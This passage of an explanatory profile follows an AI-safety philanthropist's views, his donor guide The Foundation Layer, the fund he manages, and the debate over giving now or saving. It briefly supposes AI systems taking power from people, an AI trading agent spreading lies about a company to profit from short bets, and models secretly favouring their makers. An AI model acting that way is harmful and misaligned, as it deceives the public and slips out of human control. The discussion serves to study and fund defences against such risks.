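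His worries include AI systems that take power from people, and AI that speeds up wars between great powers or the development of doomsday weapons. The reasoning resembles his case for animals, since both compare how much is at stake with how much one person can do about it. But nobody can count the catastrophes a grant prevented the way an animal charity can count the hens it gets out of cages.

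Such choices usually depend on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Longview calls itself risk-neutral and hopes that a few very successful grants will make up for many failures. Greenberg raised a standard objection with John, using a bet that has a 51 per cent chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Each round raises expected value by 2 per cent, so someone who cares only about expected value keeps playing. After ten rounds, expected value is up by about 22 per cent, but the chance that anything is left is roughly one in 840.

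John called himself "pretty fanatical" about expected value. He admitted that this bet sounded stressful but said the alternatives are also bad. For example, a rule that ignores tiny probabilities might treat a 1 per cent chance of something wonderful as very important and a 0.99 per cent chance as worthless. Greenberg accepts that maximising expected value makes sense for small, repeated bets. Most grants fit that description because no single one uses up a donor's fortune. But this defence is weaker for grants meant to prevent human extinction. Each is still a small part of the donor's fortune, but extinction either happens or doesn't, so good and bad luck can't average out over repeated outcomes.

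### Whose values should AI follow?

John thinks there is no objective answer about what is right, so he doesn't share some people's hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work it out for itself. He expects psychology to explain people's moral judgments without any moral facts, and he has never seen a convincing account of how anyone could discover such facts. When he says that utilitarianism is true, he means that it best expresses his own considered values and that he recommends it to others. He guessed that Greenberg, after a philosophy PhD, would have about a one in twenty chance of agreeing with him.

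People will have to choose which values to give AI, and John thinks very few are working on the question. He expects AI eventually to make most of society's decisions, and he doubts that developers can yet make it absorb human values reliably. Even if they could, they might choose his utilitarianism, Greenberg's values or one of hundreds of democratic procedures. Greenberg pointed out that the problem arises even with simple tasks. An AI agent with access to someone's trading and Twitter accounts could make money by spreading lies about a company and betting against its shares. Whether it does so depends on values its owner may never have mentioned.

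John did sketch one answer, which grew out of an argument by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing who they would be in it. He thought that if they had an equal chance of being anyone, they would choose to maximise average welfare. Greenberg objected that this assumes they care only about welfare, and suggested that they might not know what they would value either. John liked the idea and said that people in that position would probably want everyone to have equal power to pursue their own values, because extra power is worth less the more of it one has. With superintelligent AI, that might mean dividing the universe into equal portions.

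That is a strange proposal for a classical utilitarian, who would normally want the whole universe used to produce happiness. Some owners might fill their portions with suffering. Animals and AI systems would have no portion unless somebody counted them as claimants.

John takes seriously the possibility that AI might be a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. He argues that scientists can't say what consciousness is even in humans, so they have little hope of telling which lines of code, if any, are conscious in a program that behaves like a person. He fears that humanity could hand over the universe to machines that feel nothing, or to machines that suffer. People might also upload their minds to computers and create copies that aren't conscious. Earlier in the interview he said that consciousness and beliefs are "also fake". It's hard to tell how seriously he meant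 this, but it is in tension with these fears and with an introduction that called conscious experience uniquely precious.

John is less strictly utilitarian than he used to be. Greenberg doubted that anyone really values an insect's happiness as much as an equal amount of happiness in someone they love. John said that three years earlier he would have insisted that he did, and would have argued for giving a donated organ to maggots if they would enjoy eating it. He now thinks that answer would probably have been in bad faith. Part of him is still a strict utilitarian, while another part cares more about the people close to him. He compares the two to roommates who have to get along. He used to assume that he should do whatever he endorsed after careful reflection, but he is no longer sure why reflection should always take priority.

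Greenberg's philosophy, which he calls valueism, is to work out what you value for its own sake and then pursue it effectively. He and his colleagues have identified 22 categories of such values, including happiness, truth and nature. John worries that a questionnaire is too shallow for this, because studying ethics in college overturned much of what he had thought he valued. Greenberg agrees that people can be badly wrong about their own values. But he asks what John's endorsement of utilitarianism could rest on, if John can't prove it, except another thing John happens to value.

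John called this a good challenge. He described endorsement as a distinct mental process, a kind of warm glow that comes from considering moral arguments, but allowed that it might not exist. He also said that moral arguments have no built-in direction, since anyone who dislikes a conclusion can reject a premise instead. This concedes most of Greenberg's point. If what people already care about decides whether they accept the conclusion or reject a premise, then a philosophy PhD is a more thorough way of finding out one's values, and John's preference for the values he finds that way is itself one of his values.

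## Independent advising and The Foundation Layer since 2025

John had left Longview by March 2025, when he took a grant to work for himself. In his Manifund application, he mentioned four years at Longview, which puts his start there in about 2021, and asked for money to change careers and spend up to six months advising several philanthropists. He planned to focus on US AI policy and areas that Open Philanthropy neglected, and to try to bring about the largest biosecurity prize ever.

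The whole $50,000 came from Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models. Nanda is one of Manifund's regrantors, experts in AI safety who each get at least $100,000 to give away and can make small grants quickly. He had encouraged John to apply. He gave $20,000 at first and another $30,000 after his budget grew. Manifund's page *Neel Nanda* lists both payments, and only three projects listed there have received more from him.

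Austin Chen approved the grant on Manifund's behalf. He thought John's work at Longview had earned him some room to experiment, and said that nonprofits usually pay too little for even their successful staff to take career risks. He also liked the idea of a large biosecurity prize because he thinks funders use prizes too rarely. Nanda and Chen agreed to keep some of John's plans private, so outsiders can't tell whom he advised or what those people funded. With so little in writing, Manifund was relying mostly on his record. Neither his biography from that August nor the page of the fund he now manages mentions the prize.

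In August 2025 Clearer Thinking described him as an adviser to several philanthropists and a visiting scholar at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The centre runs five research programmes on the nature and effects of AI, according to a Loughborough University profile of its executive director, Dr Stephen Cave. John's listed interests were philanthropy, the ethics of advanced AI and international AI security.

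He has since become Senior AI Program Officer at the Effective Institutions Project, which advises donors and tries to improve how powerful institutions make decisions. Ian David Moss founded it in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's directory of advocacy groups. It started with $95,000 from an effective altruism fund in 2021 and received $300,000 over 18 months from the Packard Foundation in 2022. Longview was among its partners.

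Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* reports that most of the project's resources were by then going to AI. Its staff had run a workshop for funders who planned to give hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024, and were preparing a six-session course for donors. They also commissioned research on how the 2024 elections might affect US AI policy. The job combines John's interests in political institutions and philanthropy.

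### The argument of the guide

John published *The Foundation Layer*, a guide for wealthy people with little technical knowledge, in early 2026. Its appendices cover how AI works, whether it could be conscious and how a donor can get started. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, recommended the guide to philanthropists interested in AI safety. Longterm Wiki's page on the guide includes a copy of its overview from March 2026.

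John argues that there is a meaningful chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly everything people can do, within a few years. People usually have decades to adapt to a new technology and correct their mistakes, but he writes that AI is improving and spreading faster than any technology before it, and that it increasingly designs itself. The last point matters most, because if AI speeds up the work of building better AI, past progress is a poor guide to how much time is left. His case doesn't depend on a confident forecast, since someone who thought AGI had a one-in-ten chance of arriving within five years would still have good reason to prepare for it.

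He groups the dangers into three kinds. People could lose control of AI systems that act against their wishes. AI could help someone develop powerful new technologies, such as novel bioweapons. And a small group could use AI to gain radical power over everyone else.

John says these problems mostly have clear, tractable solutions and that the constraint is time. This is too optimistic. Researchers can name promising lines of work on controlling AI, but nobody knows whether these will be enough for systems more capable than people. A treaty between rival powers is also hard to reach, even when everyone can see what it should contain.

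His case for philanthropy is that donors have already done as much for AGI safety as governments and AI companies have, with a tiny fraction of the resources. That would be hard to check, since nobody has a common measure of what each group achieved. The economic argument is better. Safety research is a public good, so a company that pays for it bears the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit. Governments exist partly to fund public goods, but they can be slow. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), told Semafor that the US and British AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff, The Next Web reported in September 2026. He sees philanthropy as paying for public goods until regulators are ready.

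John also writes that philanthropists "became the glue that held the world together" in the Cold War. They did fund useful work, such as the first Pugwash conference, which the industrialist Cyrus Eaton financed and where scientists from both sides discussed nuclear weapons. But governments negotiated the arms treaties, and most of John's proposals for AI would also eventually need governments to act.

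### Five areas for donors

John recommends five areas, which Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* also lists as the targets of a fund he manages.

The first is alignment science, which he defines as work to make AI reliably follow instructions. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one of the larger programmes. The first round of its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees, fewer than one applicant in 13. Many researchers evidently want money for this work, though some of the proposals may have deserved rejection.

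AISI's *The Alignment Project* has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI, a government body, runs it with help from companies and philanthropic funds, so the distinction John draws between donors and everyone else is less clear in practice. But the project is closed to applications, and AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, which leaves a gap that donors could fill.

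Reliable obedience solves only part of the problem, because an obedient AI would also carry out a dictator's orders. In his 2025 interview, John had asked whose values AI should follow, and in the guide he addresses part of that question separately, under the distribution of power.

Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. A model is a file of numbers, and a trillion numbers stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once the file is public, nobody can recall it. Founders Pledge says more and more institutions will matter to the future of AI because of better algorithms, cheaper computing and leaked models. The same trends make nonproliferation harder each year.

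John also wants technology for checking that countries keep to AI treaties. AI chips are easier to track than software, because they are physical objects and large numbers of them use a lot of power. It is hard to let an inspector confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model without revealing its owner's secrets. Companies have little reason to build such tools before a treaty creates customers for them, so this is a good use of a donor's money. However, the tools will be useless if governments never sign a treaty.

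John's work on defensive technology concentrates on pandemics that someone might cause with AI's help. One candidate is far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that could disinfect the air in occupied rooms. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Information* explains that far-UVC lamps might work on nearly any airborne germ, including new ones, because the ozone layer blocks all UV-C light from the sun. Life on land has therefore never been exposed to UV-C, which often overwhelms natural defences against ultraviolet damage. For the same reason, funders want proof that the lamps are safe for people. Open Philanthropy's *Tyler Whitmer scoping work for biosecurity legal research* also lists a $900,000 grant to Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that promotes technologies for preventing pandemics.

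Much more money has since become available. Wojciech Zaremba writes in *AI 時代のレジリエンス* that in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, was completing more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI. The programme covers AI risks in general, and the foundation had not yet named the recipients. In the English version, *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba compares the task to protecting cities from fire, which took building codes, hydrants and professional fire departments. John would presumably accept the comparison but worry that society has much less time to prepare for AI than the centuries cities had to learn from fires.

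To prevent the concentration of power, John would fund audits of AI models, human oversight of advanced AI, AI tools that help people coordinate, and new economic mechanisms. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, but refusing achieves much less if AI can do those jobs. Audits might reveal whether a model secretly favours its maker. This area is closest to John's doctoral work on political accountability.

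He supports his worry about power with a figure that can't be right. He writes that AI has the backing of seven companies that account for 24 per cent of global GDP. If he means the seven largest American technology companies, their combined annual sales equal only a few per cent of world GDP. He was probably comparing their stock-market value, which reflects profits expected over many years, with the world's output in one year. The companies are still extremely powerful, but the figure overstates their share of the economy about tenfold.

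The last area is talent and infrastructure, meaning the people and organisations that the other four need. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out a tenth each year would mean giving $37 billion. With assets on this scale, the neglect John described in his chapter "Why the Problem Remains Neglected — For Now" may already be ending.

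EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of effective altruist donors, launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026 because it expects the shortage to shift from money to projects worth funding. Fellowships and courses already train many people, but the field offers them much less help in starting the organisations that could absorb large grants. A donor who follows John's advice on talent should therefore probably give more to founders and less to new introductory courses.

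### The Foundation Layer Fund

Donors can pay into The Foundation Layer Fund through the Effective Institutions Project, and John directs the grants. This gives him more control than he had as an adviser.

Some accounts credit John with 100 grants worth $70 million. Effective Institutions Project's donation page for the fund doesn't give these figures or list any donors or past grants. The total most likely covers his whole career, including the $60 million or so he advised on at Longview. If so, only about $10 million dates from after he left, and adding the two totals would count the Longview money twice. Neither the accounts nor the donation page shows how much the fund has paid out.

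John has an obvious conflict of interest. In his guide, he urges rich people to give to five areas and recommends funds and advisers, and he manages a fund for the same five areas. The more persuasive the guide is, the more money he is likely to control. The donation page names him as manager, links the fund to the guide and gives his email address for major donors. That is adequate disclosure, but donors still have to judge whether he is the right person to choose the grants.

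The donation page describes no internal checks like those Longview uses. John could answer much of the concern by publishing the fund's grants, the reasons for them and any ties he has to the recipients. Until then, someone who finds the guide convincing can act on it without using his fund. Anyone considering a large gift would be wise to get advice from a person who doesn't manage a fund.

### Giving now or waiting

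John wants donors to act soon. His former co-author MacAskill has argued that the largest donors should keep most of their money for now, though he doesn't present this as a reply to John. He makes the case to his colleague Tom Davidson in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group to which Nanda later gave $200,000. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does so much of the work of improving AI that progress accelerates sharply.

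MacAskill thinks a donor who invests with this in mind could plausibly make 10 to 100 times their money, because markets don't seem to expect it. The money might also buy more. Charities grow slowly today because good staff are hard to find, and AI workers could remove that limit. Donors could use AI to research biodefence, information security and neglected subjects such as population ethics. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions would find what he calls "crazy philanthropic bargains".

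If a dollar saved becomes ten, a dollar given now has to do more than ten times as much good as a dollar given later to be the better choice. Even if there is a 50% chance that the saved money comes too late, because of a catastrophe or because people have lost control, each dollar saved still leaves an average of five dollars to spend. To beat that, a gift today has to reduce the danger or build something that later money can't buy.

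High returns also matter less if everyone else gets them. Suppose a donor gives $100 million to AI safety this year and other donors give $900 million (both figures are invented), so she supplies a tenth of the total. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, she will have $1 billion to give, but Ransohoff's estimate implies that AI fortunes could by then supply $37 billion a year. Her share would be under 3 per cent. Those fortunes are largely in AI companies and might grow tenfold too, in which case her share would be under 0.3 per cent. MacAskill and Davidson discuss crowding out by new money and the danger that heavy spending attracts grifters. MacAskill's conclusion holds only if AI creates enough good projects to absorb all that money.

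Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* uses Timaeus, an AI safety research group, as an example of what early funding can do. In August 2023, four people used Manifund's platform to give $143,000 to help start the group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculates that if the original gift had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting. A 53-fold return is within the range MacAskill hopes for from AI shares. But Manifund chose its biggest success as the example, and it was trying to raise money for more regranting. The later grant also shows only that another funder was impressed, not that the research made AI safer.

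Delay would harm some of John's five areas more than others. Some alignment research can't wait, because MacAskill's plan relies on AI systems that do the research donors ask for, and someone has to make those systems trustworthy first. Lamps need safety trials and factories, and treaties need years of negotiation. The case for training people looks weaker if AI will soon do their jobs, but somebody has to run the new organisations in the meantime. MacAskill worries that good philanthropy might depend on learning from a series of real projects, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. If so, donors who wait will have a lot of money but little experience of giving it away.

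The disagreement is partly one of degree. In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give about 5 per cent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. A published reply argued for 30 to 50 per cent. MacAskill also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can't use up the good opportunities available today.

A donor who waits might also stop wanting to give. MacAskill and Davidson consider having donors irrevocably hand their money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor go further and suggest that wealthy people consider letting others do much of their giving. John's fund already offers a small version of this, and its donors face the same difficulty of finding someone whose judgment will still deserve trust years after they give.
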